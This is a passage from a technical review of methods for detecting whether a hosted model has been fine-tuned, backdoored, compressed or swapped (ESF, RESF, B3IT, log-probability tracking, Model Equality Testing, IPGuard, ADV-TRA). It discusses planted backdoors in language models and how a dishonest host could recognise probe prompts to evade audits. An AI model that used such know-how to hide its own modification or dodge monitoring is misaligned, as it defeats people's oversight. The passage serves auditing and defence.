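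The owner doesn't know q in advance. For a small weight change Δ, however, the divergence is approximately

½ Δᵀ F Δ,

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the log-probabilities respond to the weights. If Δ is equally likely to point in any direction, the average divergence is proportional to the trace of F, the sum of its diagonal entries. Computing the trace requires a gradient for every token in the vocabulary. Hu and colleagues therefore replace it with something cheaper, the length of the gradient of the entropy H. They show that a large entropy gradient guarantees a large trace.

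A prompt can have a large trace and no entropy gradient. When two tokens tie exactly, entropy is at its maximum, so a small shift in probability toward either token barely changes it. If the gap between the two tokens' scores is equally sensitive to the weights at every probability split, the entropy gradient is zero at 50–50 and largest at about 82–18. RESF therefore avoids the exact ties that most of the image methods look for.

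The full objective is ‖∇H‖ − λH, where λ sets the balance between the two terms. Subtracting the entropy H favours prompts on which the original model nearly always gives the same token, to reduce false alarms. The chance of any other token is at most 1 − e^(−H), not H / log|V| as Hu and colleagues state, where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. For a two-way tie and a vocabulary of 100,000, their formula gives 6%, while the correct limit gives 50%, which is the true chance. When H is 0.1, the correct limit is 9.5%. Low entropy still makes the answers steadier, but much less than the published formula implies.

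The search first adjusts the prompt for 500 steps as a list of vectors that need not match any real tokens. It then turns the vectors into 20 real tokens over another 200 steps, while trying to preserve the sensitivity. Making 100 prompts for a model with 7 billion weights took about eight hours on two graphics cards.

### RESF's two checks

A host may legitimately change the temperature, so Hu and colleagues look for changes that temperature can't explain. A lower temperature raises every probability to the same power β and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose the original model answers "Yes" 60% of the time, "Sure" 30% and "No" 10%. Halving the temperature gives β = 2 and changes these to 78%, 20% and 2%. The tokens' ranking from most to least likely stays the same.

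The owner records the original model's token distribution for each prompt at a fairly high temperature (0.7 in the experiments), leaving out tokens with a probability below 1%. The owner then sends each prompt to the suspect model up to 100 times and applies two checks.

- An unlisted token raises the alarm if it appears too early. If unlisted tokens have a total probability of 0.1%, "too early" means within the first 11 answers.
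- From the 30th answer on, the owner finds the β that best fits the answers so far and computes Pearson's statistic, Σ (observed − expected)² / expected, over the tokens. A value above a set limit raises the alarm.

Suppose 100 answers contain 50 "Yes", 20 "Sure" and 30 "No". Lowering the temperature would make "No" even rarer, so the best permitted fit is the recorded distribution, which predicts counts of 60, 30 and 10. Pearson's statistic is 45, above the limit of about 14.5, so the owner raises the alarm. The same answers would pass ESF because all three tokens are on its list.

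Both checks can exceed their intended false-alarm rates. The first check's formula rounds the number of answers up, so if unlisted tokens have a total probability of 2%, the owner checks one answer and the false-alarm rate is 2% instead of the intended 1%. The second check relies on an approximation that is poor for rare tokens. For example, a token with a probability of 1% has an expected count of 0.3 after 30 answers.

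### Detection rates and false alarms

Both teams tested models of the same five sizes and families. They fine-tuned each one for one pass over 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. They updated all the weights, only the last three layers, or only small added matrices (LoRA, which takes less computation). The table gives the percentage of tests in which one prompt detected the fine-tuning. ESF used one answer per prompt, and RESF used up to 100.

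| Model | ESF: all weights | ESF: last 3 layers | ESF: LoRA | RESF: all weights | RESF: last 3 layers | RESF: LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 95.2 | 45.6 | 69.4 | 78.8 | 59.1 | 37.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.8 | 71.0 | 56.2 | 80.3 | 72.7 | 37.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 98.2 | 81.4 | 65.6 | 87.7 | 73.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 100 | 95.2 | 80.0 | 81.8 | 50.4 | 39.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 72.0 | 55.4 | 64.2 | 75.3 | 70.4 | 32.0 |

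ESF did better than RESF in most cases and used far fewer answers. With five prompts, the reported detection rates for this fine-tuning were at least 99.8% for ESF and 97.8% for RESF. Both teams also planted backdoors by including a trigger in 500 of the 5,000 examples, and the results were broadly similar. ESF's lowest single-prompt detection rate in the main experiments was 43.4%, for models whose weights had been stored in 8 bits.

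The choice of prompt made a large difference. Hu and colleagues tested their two checks on a backdoor planted in Qwen2.5-0.5B by fine-tuning all its weights. The checks detected it 23.7% of the time with unoptimised prompts and 89.4% of the time with RESF prompts. Prompts optimised only to maximise the entropy gradient detected it 64.3% of the time, so the entropy penalty helped too. After much lighter fine-tuning, with ten steps on the poisoned data, one prompt detected the change 37.65% of the time and five prompts detected it 98.8% of the time.

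RESF's false-alarm rate with one prompt was between 0.24% and 1.52%, depending on the model. Raising the temperature of an unmodified model from 0.7 to 1.0 increased the rate from 1.53% to 2.12%. ESF had no false alarms when the host sampled from at most the top 50 tokens, but Bai and colleagues measured a rate of 11.2% with the top 100. The rate would probably be higher if the host sampled from the whole vocabulary.

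The five-prompt results are harder to accept. ESF's false-alarm rate with top-100 sampling reportedly fell from 11.2% with one prompt to 2.8% with five. If one unlisted token is enough for an alarm, adding prompts can only increase the false-alarm rate, and five independent prompts should raise it to about 45%.

RESF's results have a similar problem, and Hu and colleagues don't state how they combine the prompts. On Mistral, one prompt detects LoRA fine-tuning 32% of the time, so five prompts raise 1.6 alarms on average. This means that two or more prompts can raise an alarm in at most 80% of tests. To reach the reported 97.8%, the owner would have to act on a single alarm, but the false-alarm rate would then be at least the single-prompt rate of 0.24%, and Hu and colleagues report 0.01%. Pooling all the answers into one statistic could raise detection and lower false alarms together, but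 they don't describe doing this, so the single-prompt figures are the safer guide.

### Recognisable prompts and replaced models

As with image probes, a dishonest host could recognise the optimised prompts and treat them differently. One way to recognise them is by their high perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, ordinary Alpaca text scored about 20, RESF prompts about 5,700 and ESF prompts more than 5 million. When Bai and colleagues kept the search closer to natural text, perplexity fell to 66, but detection also fell, to 27.6% with one prompt and 93.4% with five. Both teams also scattered the optimised tokens through ordinary text, which reduced perplexity to 43 for ESF and 32 for RESF, and they report that the prompts remained effective.

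Like SDBF, neither method helps much in determining a model's lineage. Using one ESF prompt, Bai and colleagues detected the change 66.6% of the time when they replaced Qwen2.5-0.5B with its larger relative Qwen2.5-7B, less often than they detected full fine-tuning of the smaller model. With five prompts, they reported a detection rate of at least 99.8% for every replacement they tried, the same minimum as for ordinary fine-tuning.

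## Watching commercial language models for changes (B3IT)

A customer of a commercial language model doesn't have the weights needed to make ESF or RESF prompts, and neither does a researcher who wants to know whether last month's results still hold. For people in this position, Chauvin and colleagues designed B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), which they presented at ICML in 2026. It uses short prompts on which two or more words tie as the model's most likely first word. Chauvin and colleagues call these prompts border inputs, and they are the language-model counterpart of an image on a decision boundary. ("Word" here means a token.)

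### Why a tie reveals more at low temperature

As the temperature falls, a language model picks its highest-scoring word more often. Suppose a small change in the weights raises the score of word B by 0.01. The table gives the probability of word A before and after the change, first when A and B were tied and then when A was ahead by 0.1.

| Temperature | A and B tied | A ahead by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
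| 1 | 50% to 49.8% | 52.5% to 52.2% |
| 0.1 | 50% to 47.5% | 73.1% to 71.1% |
| 0.01 | 50% to 26.9% | 99.995% to 99.988% |
| 0.001 | 50% to 0.005% | 100% to 100% |

At a temperature of 1, it would take tens of thousands of answers to notice the change, whether the words were tied or A was ahead. At 0.001, a handful of answers is enough if the words were tied, but no realistic number is if A was ahead.

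Chauvin and colleagues express this as a signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the change in the probabilities with the random variation between answers. For two words, the squared ratio is

δ² p(1 − p) / T²,

where δ is the shift in the gap between the two scores, p is A's probability and T is the temperature. At a tie, p(1 − p) is 1/4 at every temperature. Dividing T by 10 therefore makes the squared ratio 100 times larger, and the user needs about 100 times fewer answers. If A leads by a margin m, p(1 − p) shrinks roughly as e^(−m/T). That is much faster than T² shrinks, so the ratio tends to zero.

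Their theorem extends this to any number of words. As T approaches zero, the ratio grows without limit if two or more words tie for the top score, and falls to zero if one word leads. This applies to very small changes in the weights. A change larger than the margin can still replace the leading word, just as it can flip a classifier's label. The theorem also has an exception for changes that raise all the tied scores by exactly the same amount, which a random change almost never does.

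The proof also shows how much the number of tied words matters. If a change affects only the last layer and is equally likely to point in any direction, the average squared ratio at low temperature is proportional to

(‖h‖² + 1)(1 − 1/k) / T²,

where h is the output of the last hidden layer and k is the number of tied words. The factor 1 − 1/k is the flip rate of a classifier at an exact tie between k classes. Going from two tied words to three raises it only from 1/2 to 2/3, so two-way ties are good enough. The theorem holds whatever the weights are, so a user can rely on it without knowing them.

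### Where the ties come from

If computers stored scores with unlimited precision, two words would almost never tie. Chauvin and colleagues give two reasons why ties are common in practice. The first is rounding. In bfloat16, scores between 16 and 32 can only be multiples of 0.125, so 20.02 and 19.97 both become 20. The second is the numerical noise that caused false alarms in the earlier tests. When two scores are close enough, this noise sometimes puts one word ahead and sometimes the other.

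The noise probably matters more at a temperature of exactly zero. Software that takes the highest score usually breaks an exact tie the same way every time, so a user would see only one answer. At a temperature just above zero, the software picks among the tied words at random. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, a plain-language account, Chauvin reports that many services behave differently at zero than at temperatures very close to zero, and calls the difference a mystery. The difference in how ties are broken might help explain it.

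Noise can split the answers unevenly, although the theory assumes that the tied words are equally likely. A prompt might produce one word 90% of the time and another 10%. A user who tried such a prompt three times would have a 27% chance of seeing both words, compared with 75% for an even split. If uneven prompts are much more common than even ones, many of the prompts a user finds will be uneven.

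### Finding the prompts and checking them later

The whole procedure uses ordinary requests to the service.

1. Collect strings that the model reads as a single token. If its vocabulary isn't public, use strings that are single tokens in many other models.
2. Send each string three times at the lowest temperature the service allows, and look only at the first word of each answer.
3. Keep the strings that produced more than one answer. The experiments used five.
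4. Send each of these prompts 50 times and record the answers.
5. Later, send each prompt three more times and compare the new answers with the recorded ones.

The number of tries in step 2 comes from calculating how many requests it takes to find a tied prompt. Two tries miss half of the evenly tied prompts and three miss only a quarter, but the third try adds a request for each untied prompt. If 1% of prompts are tied, finding one takes about 400 requests with two tries per prompt, 399 with three and 456 with four. Three tries require the fewest requests unless more than 75% of prompts are tied, though only slightly fewer than two.

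B3IT can't reveal a change that the host made before the user recorded the answers. Once the model changes, the ties also break and the prompts stop working, so the user has to search for new ones. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids this search by using one fixed set of prompts for every model, before and after any change.

### False alarms with two tied words

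In the simplest version of B3IT, the user raises the alarm if any word appears among the recorded answers but not the new ones, or the reverse. Suppose k words are equally likely, and the user has n₁ recorded answers and n₂ new ones. If nothing has changed, the chance of a false alarm is at most

k(1 − 1/k)^n₁ + k(1 − 1/k)^n₂.

The first term is an upper bound on the chance that the recorded answers lack one of the tied words, and the second is the same bound for the new answers. With two tied words and 50 recorded answers, the first term is negligible. With three new answers, the second is 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%, which is the chance that all three are the same word. With ten new answers, it falls to about 0.2%. With three tied words, ten new answers still leave a false-alarm rate of about 5%, so more are needed.

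Missed changes are much less of a problem here. If a change breaks the tie completely, every new answer will be the same word, and the user will miss the change only if all 50 recorded answers were that word too. The chance of that is 1 in 2⁵⁰. But a change that only turns an even split into 70–30 can easily go unnoticed, since both words still appear.

Using five prompts causes more false alarms if one mismatch is enough to raise the alarm. With three new answers to each prompt, an unmodified model would trigger a false alarm in 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%, of checks. In the experiments, Chauvin and colleagues therefore averaged a distance over the prompts. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between each word's recorded share and its new share. For two evenly tied words, it is 1/6 if the three new answers split two to one and 1/2 if they are all the same.

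On an unmodified model with five such pairs, the average reaches 1/2 only if each of the five prompts gives three identical answers, which has a probability of (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1%. If a change breaks all five ties, the average is at least 1/2. Averaging therefore gives a low false-alarm rate with only 15 short answers. Lopsided prompts contribute less. For example, if a word that used to appear 90% of the time now appears every time, the distance is only 0.1.

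### The test on nine open models

To measure how small a change B3IT can detect, Chauvin and colleagues altered nine open models with 0.5 to 9 billion weights. They used TinyChange, a graded set of alterations introduced in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025). The alterations include ordinary and LoRA fine-tuning, removing some of the weights, and adding random noise to the weights. The mildest fine-tuning is one training step on one example, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. The examples are real conversations with GPT-4, so they resemble what the models already produce.

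Between 105 and 1,182 of the 20,000 short prompts tried on each model were border inputs (0.5% to 5.9%). OLMo 2 began every answer with the same token, so the team used the second token instead. They mixed the test prompts with simulated customer traffic to reproduce the noise of a real service.

With five prompts and three new answers to each, B3IT reached an average AUC of 0.9. Checking a model this way every hour would cost about $2.20 a year at OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1. The next-best method that uses only the model's answers, a version of *Model Equality Testing* at temperature zero, reached 0.61 at that cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. After a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, B3IT's AUC was still 0.87.

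This is far less fine-tuning than anybody would use to adapt a model to a new task, so B3IT is sensitive enough for an owner worried about unauthorised fine-tuning. But the AUC doesn't show how often a user would get a false alarm. Hourly checks add up to 8,760 a year, so even at the 0.1% rate worked out above, an unmodified model would cause about nine false alarms a year. A user can rule out most of them by sending the prompts again after an alarm.

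### When the service also returns probabilities

Some services return the log probabilities of the most likely words along with the answer. Chauvin and colleagues found that 164 of 710 working endpoints (23%) did so on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. An endpoint is one model offered by one provider. Each answer came with 5 to 20 log probabilities, depending on the provider.

These numbers give much more information than the word itself. If a word's probability rises from 50% to 51%, its log probability rises from −0.693 to −0.673. A user can detect this change in a few answers if the numerical noise is well below 0.02. Somebody who sees only words would need roughly 10,000 answers.

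For log-probability tracking, the user sends the single letter "x" several times and averages the log probability of each possible first word. The user repeats this later, takes the absolute difference between the old and new averages for each word, and averages these differences. To check whether the result could be noise, the user pools the old and new answers, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the average difference. If random splits rarely produce a difference as large as the original one, the service has probably changed.

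The words don't need to be tied, because the log probabilities change even when one word is much more likely than the others. Longer prompts improved the AUC by only about one percentage point. The next table shows the results on 290 altered versions of five open models. In the quiz, the user compares the model's accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions.

| Method | What the user compares | AUC | Cost per year |
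|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities of the first word | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra quiz | Share of correct answers | 0.878 | $332 |
| *Model Equality Testing* | Answers of 50 tokens | 0.670 | $146 |

The $0.14 pays for one log-probability request an hour, so collecting ten new answers takes ten hours. B3IT's $2.20 pays for a complete check of 15 answers every hour. Sending ten log-probability requests every hour would cost about $1.40, which is closer to B3IT's price than the published $0.14.

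All three methods in the table had trouble detecting LoRA fine-tuning. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, one LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning, and 256 LoRA steps moved them about as far as one ordinary step. The learning rate of 10⁻⁶ is far lower than people normally use for LoRA, so real LoRA fine-tuning should be easier to detect.

A provider can also make tracking harder. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which makes each check more expensive. A host that recognises repeated requests for a single letter could store the old answer and keep returning it. B3IT's five prompts are harder to guess because each user finds different ones, but repeated one-token prompts are still easy to notice.

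### Comparing whole answers with a trusted copy

*Model Equality Testing* is more expensive because it compares longer answers, but it can use a copy of the model that the user trusts as its reference. For open models, the user can run the published weights and detect a modification the host made before monitoring began.

The method compares two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions where their tokens match. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, it detected a median of 77.4% of compressed and watermarked models at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

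The test also detected fine-tuning on material unrelated to its prompts. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples of code, then compared how the original and fine-tuned models continued passages from Wikipedia. They detected the fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps. Fine-tuning for one purpose evidently changes a model's answers to other prompts, so a user doesn't need to guess what a host might have trained the model for.

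In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 endpoints for four Llama models at nine companies. They raised the alarm only if an endpoint differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit version of Meta's published weights. Eleven endpoints did. Each check cost less than $1. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the published weights as an entirely different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was. Every endpoint at Together AI passed, even though the company had disclosed that it compressed models. (One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, and the paper discloses this.)

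So a pass doesn't prove that the host is running the published weights. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) gives the same warning after applying the test to three unofficial resellers of commercial models.

### Changes on commercial services

Log-probability tracking is cheap enough to run on many services at once. Chauvin and colleagues sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints at ten providers for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Nine were on Fireworks' 14 monitored endpoints, and none were on OpenAI's 19.

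These changes were probably large, because the team avoided false alarms by ignoring any average difference below 1.0. A difference of 1.0 corresponds to a typical word becoming 2.7 times more or less likely, which a single step of fine-tuning would be very unlikely to cause. No provider confirmed a change. Lambda and Nebius replied that they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with published weights, which customers might expect to stay the same.

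B3IT works on many more services because it needs only the words a model produces. Chauvin and colleagues searched for border inputs on 131 inexpensive endpoints, covering 78 models from 34 providers. They found at least one on 73% of the endpoints with 1,000 prompts and on 76% with 2,000. The figure rose to 78% when they included models that have to write out some reasoning before they answer. One endpoint yielded 206 border inputs from about 1,000 prompts, while 29 yielded none. Two of those 29 hid their reasoning, so the team couldn't see the first word the model produced.

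For the monitoring, they used an earlier list of 93 endpoints and found usable prompts for 53. They checked those 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days in early 2026. Hourly checks would have cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year, and finding the prompts and recording the answers cost less than half a cent per endpoint.

The B3IT study counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this condition. Chance alone is very unlikely to produce this pattern, because an unmodified model with five even ties would reach 0.5 on only about one day in a thousand. Eight changes in 23 days correspond to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate from log-probability tracking. The two studies covered different endpoints and used different thresholds, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily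 mean that services had become less stable.

One of the eight changes has a public explanation. According to Together AI's *Changelog* (2026), the company began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a model about twice as large, on January 29, 2026. This confirms that B3IT can detect a replaced model on a commercial service, but replacing a model is a much larger change than fine-tuning it. None of the eight changes is known to have been caused by fine-tuning.

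Two other changes affected DeepSeek-V3-0324, each at a different company. Together AI had announced on January 23 that it was redirecting that model to DeepSeek-V3.1, and Chauvin and colleagues suggest that the two companies may have made a similar swap. This is plausible, but Together AI's announcement isn't direct evidence of what other companies did.

### What could have caused a change

A broken tie shows that the scores changed, which could result from fine-tuning, compression or a replaced model. The host could also change the scores without touching the weights, by moving the model to new processors, updating its software or adding hidden instructions to every prompt. In three incidents in 2025, somebody changed the hidden instructions of Grok, xAI's chatbot, on the social network X.

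Border inputs are so sensitive that most stop being border inputs when a different provider hosts the same model. Chauvin and colleagues compared different providers' endpoints for the same model. If a prompt was a border input on one endpoint, its odds of being one on another were 2.4 times those of other prompts. If 1% of other prompts are border inputs on the second endpoint, only about 2.4% of the first endpoint's border inputs are too. For endpoints with different models, the odds were 1.07 times those of other prompts. So border inputs give a little information about which model is running, but a user who records answers at one provider can't expect them to match at another, even if both run the same weights.

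A fault that affects only some requests is harder to detect. Infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks. If 16% of requests go to a version that always gives the same one of two equally likely words, an even split becomes 58–42. Three answers per prompt would almost never reveal this shift.

The user needs evidence from outside the test to find out what caused a change. The simplest is a statement from the provider, although it may be less informative than it seems. Under the policy in *Deprecations*, Together AI can redirect an endpoint to an "upgrade" after three days' notice, and upgrades include fine-tuning improvements, safety tuning and bug fixes. The same page lists the switch from the Mistral model to the Ministral one as an upgrade within the same lineage, whereas Chauvin calls the new model entirely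 different. A change that a customer detects at such a company may be a routine update that was announced in advance.

If the weights are available, the user can test possible explanations. They can compress the original weights to 8 bits and to 4 bits, run each copy and see whether either one matches the service's new answers. Running the unmodified weights on different processors, or with different software, would show whether new infrastructure could explain the change. A close match with one of these copies is good evidence for that explanation, though another cause might produce similar answers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* also compares a service with an authentic copy on the user's own computer.

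To identify a replacement, the user can compare the service with other known models. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to choose from a short list of numbers, letters or colours. They repeat five such questions, for 250 requests in total, and record how often the model gives each answer. They then compare these frequencies with records from trusted endpoints to find the most likely replacement. In simulations based on recorded answers from 16 models, they usually identified the right one. But they found that changing the settings can trigger an alarm even when the model is the same, and that the answers alone aren't enough to distinguish a replaced model from other changes to the service.

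Log probabilities sometimes narrow down the cause of a change. On one endpoint at Chutes, a hosting company, the output words changed while their probabilities stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues concluded that the provider had probably altered how the software converts tokens into text. Fine-tuning would normally have changed the probabilities too.

Fine-tuning is difficult to confirm because the user has no copy of the new model to compare with the service. If neither a compressed version of the original nor any known model matches the new answers, a provenance test can show whether the service still runs a model derived from the original. Hidden instructions could still have caused the change, because they can alter the answers without changing the weights. To confirm fine-tuning, the owner would need the host's training records or the deployed file.

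## Telling a fine-tuned copy from an independently trained classifier (IPGuard and IrisFP)

A lineage test needs probes that keep their labels on fine-tuned copies but not on unrelated networks, which rules out inputs as sensitive as B3IT's. An owner who has an image classifier's weights can control how far each probe lies from the decision boundary. Cao and colleagues used this idea in IPGuard, which they posted in 2019 and published in 2021.

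### How IPGuard places its probes

Cao and colleagues start from an image that the original model puts in class i, and pick another class, j. Writing z for the original's raw scores, they change the image to minimise

max(0, z_i − z_j + k) + max(0, max_{t≠i,j} z_t − z_i).

The first term is zero once j's score exceeds i's by at least k. The second is zero once no third class scores above i. Suppose k is 2 and the search is changing a picture of a cat (i) until the classifier labels it "truck" (j). If truck scores 8, cat scores 6 and every other class scores 5 or less, both terms are zero and the search stops. The owner records "truck" as the label.

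The value of k sets the probe's margin. At k = 0, the search can stop at a tie between truck and cat, and a larger k moves the image further past the boundary. Because k is measured in raw scores, two probes with the same k can lie at different distances from the boundary in pixels.

Cao and colleagues got their best results by starting from training images and setting j to the lowest-scoring class. An unrelated network would give the recorded label only if it misclassified the cat as the same improbable class.

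The owner sends the suspect model all the probes (100 in the experiments) and calls it a copy if the matching rate reaches a chosen threshold.

### Probes too close to the boundary or too far from it

Two older ways of making adversarial images can leave a probe at the wrong distance from the boundary. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes the image in one large step, which can carry it far past the boundary. An iterative version (IGSM) takes tiny steps and stops as soon as the label changes, so the image ends up barely across. Cao and colleagues made 100 probes with each method for a CIFAR-10 network and measured these matching rates, in percent.

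| Suspect | FGSM | IGSM | IPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy, all layers fine-tuned | 92 | 90 | 100 |
| Copy, last layer reset and all layers retrained | 90 | 66 | 100 |
| Copy, 7/16 of the filters removed, then retrained | 77 | 9 | 71 |
| Independent, same architecture | 6–66 | 0–1 | 0–9 |
| Independent, VGG16 | 8–78 | 0–1 | 0–1 |

With FGSM, one independent VGG16 matched on more probes than the heavily pruned copy did. With IGSM, the independent networks in the table almost never matched, but the pruned copy rarely did either. With IPGuard, the copies matched on far more probes than the independent networks did.

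These rates are for the value of k, out of many tried, that worked best on the same suspects. A real owner doesn't have the suspects in advance, so the rates are somewhat optimistic.

### Choosing the threshold

As an invented example, suppose a probe keeps its recorded label with probability 100% on an exact copy, 90% on a lightly fine-tuned copy, 50% on a heavily fine-tuned copy and 30% on an independent network. If the owner sends 20 probes that flip independently, the chance of calling each suspect a copy is as follows.

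| Matches required | Exact copy | Light fine-tuning | Heavy fine-tuning | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 20 | 100% | over 99.9% | 86.8% | 22.8% |
| 10 of 20 | 100% | over 99.9% | 58.8% | 4.8% |
| 12 of 20 | 100% | over 99.9% | 25.2% | 0.5% |
| 16 of 20 | 100% | 95.7% | 0.6% | under 0.01% |

With a threshold of 8 matches, the owner catches most heavily fine-tuned copies but falsely accuses nearly a quarter of independent developers. Raising the threshold to 12 almost eliminates false accusations, but the owner then misses most heavily fine-tuned copies. An exact copy meets any threshold, so testing on unmodified copies doesn't help choose one.

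Using more probes helps the owner tell copies from independent networks. With 100 probes and a threshold of 40 matches, the owner catches about 98% of the heavily fine-tuned copies and accuses about 2% of the independent networks. But extra probes only reduce the effect of chance. If an independent network has a true matching rate of 55% and a copy has a rate of 50%, no threshold can reliably clear the first and catch the second, however many probes the owner uses.

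Cao and colleagues wanted a measure that rewards a wide gap between the two groups. AUC doesn't, because it equals 1 whenever every copy scores above every independent network, however narrowly. For each threshold t, they therefore calculate the robustness R(t), the share of copies the test catches, and the uniqueness U(t), the share of independent networks it clears. Their measure, ARUC, is the area under the lower of the two curves:

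∫₀¹ min(R(t), U(t)) dt.

If all copies match on 52% of probes and all independent networks match on 50%, the AUC is 1 but the ARUC is only 0.02, because both curves are high only for thresholds between 50% and 52%. If the rates are 95% and 5%, the ARUC is 0.90. As k increases, the ARUC first rises because copies keep more labels, then generally falls because independent networks start to match those labels too.

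### IPGuard's results on three datasets

The next table gives IPGuard's matching rates, in percent. All the fine-tuning and retraining used the original's own training data.

| Suspect | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, last layer or all layers | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Last layer reset, then last layer or all layers retrained | 100 | 100 | 99–100 |
| Smallest weights removed, then retrained | 100 | 100 | 100 |
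| Filters removed, then retrained | 71–100 | 99–100 | 90–99 |
| Independent, same architecture | 0–9 | 0–2 | not tested |
| Independent neural network, different architecture | 0–3 | 0–1 | 0–1 |

The ARUC was 0.94 on CIFAR-10, 1.00 on CIFAR-100 and 0.98 on ImageNet. A method that searches for the smallest possible change to each image did as well, but took about 34 hours to make 100 ImageNet probes, compared with about two for IPGuard.

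Any threshold between 10% and 70% would have sorted every suspect in the table correctly. However, fine-tuning on the original training data is unlikely to move the network's decision boundary much, and a thief is more likely to have other data. The ImageNet test also lacked independent networks with the original's architecture, which had the highest matching rates of any independent networks on CIFAR-10.

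### Weaker results in later tests

IPGuard did much worse when other researchers ran it. In *United We Stand, Divided We Fall*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned CIFAR-10 copies for 50 epochs on images held out from the original's training. When they reset a copy's last layer and then retrained all layers, the copy matched the original on 62.1% of IPGuard's probes. Independent networks with the same architecture and training data matched on 63.1%, so no threshold can separate these copies from independent networks.

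The harder fine-tuning could explain why the copy matched less often than in the 2019 experiments, but not why the independent networks matched so much more often than in Cao's experiments, where their highest rate was 9%. A larger k, or target classes to which other networks also assign a relatively high probability, would raise the independent networks' match rate, so the settings may be responsible for the increase.

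*FBI* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022) compared tests at a threshold where 5% of unrelated networks are wrongly identified as copies. IPGuard detected 66.9% of modified copies with 100 queries and 72.7% with 200. Using ordinary images instead, chosen by the best selection method tested, raised detection to 95.2% and 97.6%.

### ADV-TRA: following a path across several boundaries

Xu and colleagues proposed replacing each single probe with a path of images that crosses several boundaries. If fine-tuning moves a boundary slightly, only the images close to it should flip. Their method, ADV-TRA, builds a path like this:

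1. Start from an ordinary image and move it towards another class in a fixed number of steps, which get shorter as it approaches the boundary.
2. Rescale the steps so that the last one just crosses the boundary.
3. Continue on the other side with the same step lengths in reverse order.
4. Repeat from the new position towards another class, and so on through up to ten classes.

The owner records the original's label for every image on the path. A path matches if the suspect labels fewer than half of its images differently. The owner then calculates the percentage of paths that match, which the table compares with IPGuard's percentage of matching probes on CIFAR-10.

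| Suspect | IPGuard | ADV-TRA |
|---|---|---|
| Copy, last layer fine-tuned | 97.8 | 95.2 |
| Copy, all layers fine-tuned | 94.2 | 95.0 |
| Copy, last layer reset and all layers retrained | 62.1 | 76.3 |
| Copy, adversarially trained (hardest setting) | 16.2 | 61.2 |
| Independent, same architecture and data | 63.1 | 14.3 |
| Independent, different architecture and data | 35.7 | 11.6 |

Most of the improvement comes from the independent networks, which may share one stretch of boundary with the original but are much less likely to share several in the same order. A path that crosses only one boundary could do worse than a good single-probe method, but results improved sharply as the number of classes along the path rose from two to six.

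The labels of images on the same path don't change independently. On the copy with all layers retrained, an average of 14.3% of the labels changed. If each label had changed independently at that rate, hardly any path would have lost half its original labels, but nearly a quarter did. A shift of the boundary evidently tends to change many labels on the same path, so 40 images on one path provide much less evidence than 40 unrelated ones.

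ADV-TRA reached an AUC of 1.00 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 0.96 on ImageNet, compared with 0.77, 0.80 and 0.69 for IPGuard. It also used many more queries. On the two larger datasets, each test used 100 paths of 40 images, or 4,000 queries.

Long fine-tuning still weakened the signal. On ImageNet, the share of matching paths fell below 50% within 12 epochs for every kind of fine-tuning. It levelled off for most, but when all layers were retrained after a reset, it fell to 29.0% by epoch 50. The highest share for an independent network was 14.3%, so a threshold of 20% would still detect this copy without flagging any of the independent networks. A threshold of 50% would miss the copy, though it may seem the natural choice.

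### How far from the boundary a probe should lie

In *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection*, Yang, Geng and colleagues derive a way to calculate the right distance for single probes, which neither IPGuard nor ADV-TRA gives the owner. Their method, AnaFP, starts from a training image that the original classifies with a large margin, and finds the smallest change, of size d, that reaches the boundary. It then multiplies this change by a stretch factor τ, so τ = 1 leaves the image on the boundary and τ = 1.2 moves it 20% further from its starting point.

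τ has a lower limit because modified copies must still predict the new class. Past the boundary, the new class's lead over the original class grows by about c per unit of distance, so at stretch τ the lead is about c(τ − 1)d. If a modification can shift any score by up to ε, it can lower the new class's score by ε and raise the original class's score by ε, so the lead has to exceed 2ε.

The upper limit comes from the independent networks, which should keep giving the image its original class. Suppose each of them prefers that class by at least m on the starting image, and its scores change by at most L per unit of distance. Moving the image by τd can reduce the gap by at most 2Lτd, which must stay below m. Together, the two conditions give

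1 + 2ε/(cd) < τ < m/(2Ld).

With d = 0.5, c = 4, ε = 0.2, m = 6 and L = 4, the stretch factor has to lie between 1.2 and 1.5. If heavier fine-tuning raises ε to 0.6, the lower limit rises to 1.6, above the upper limit, so no distance works for that image and the owner has to try another.

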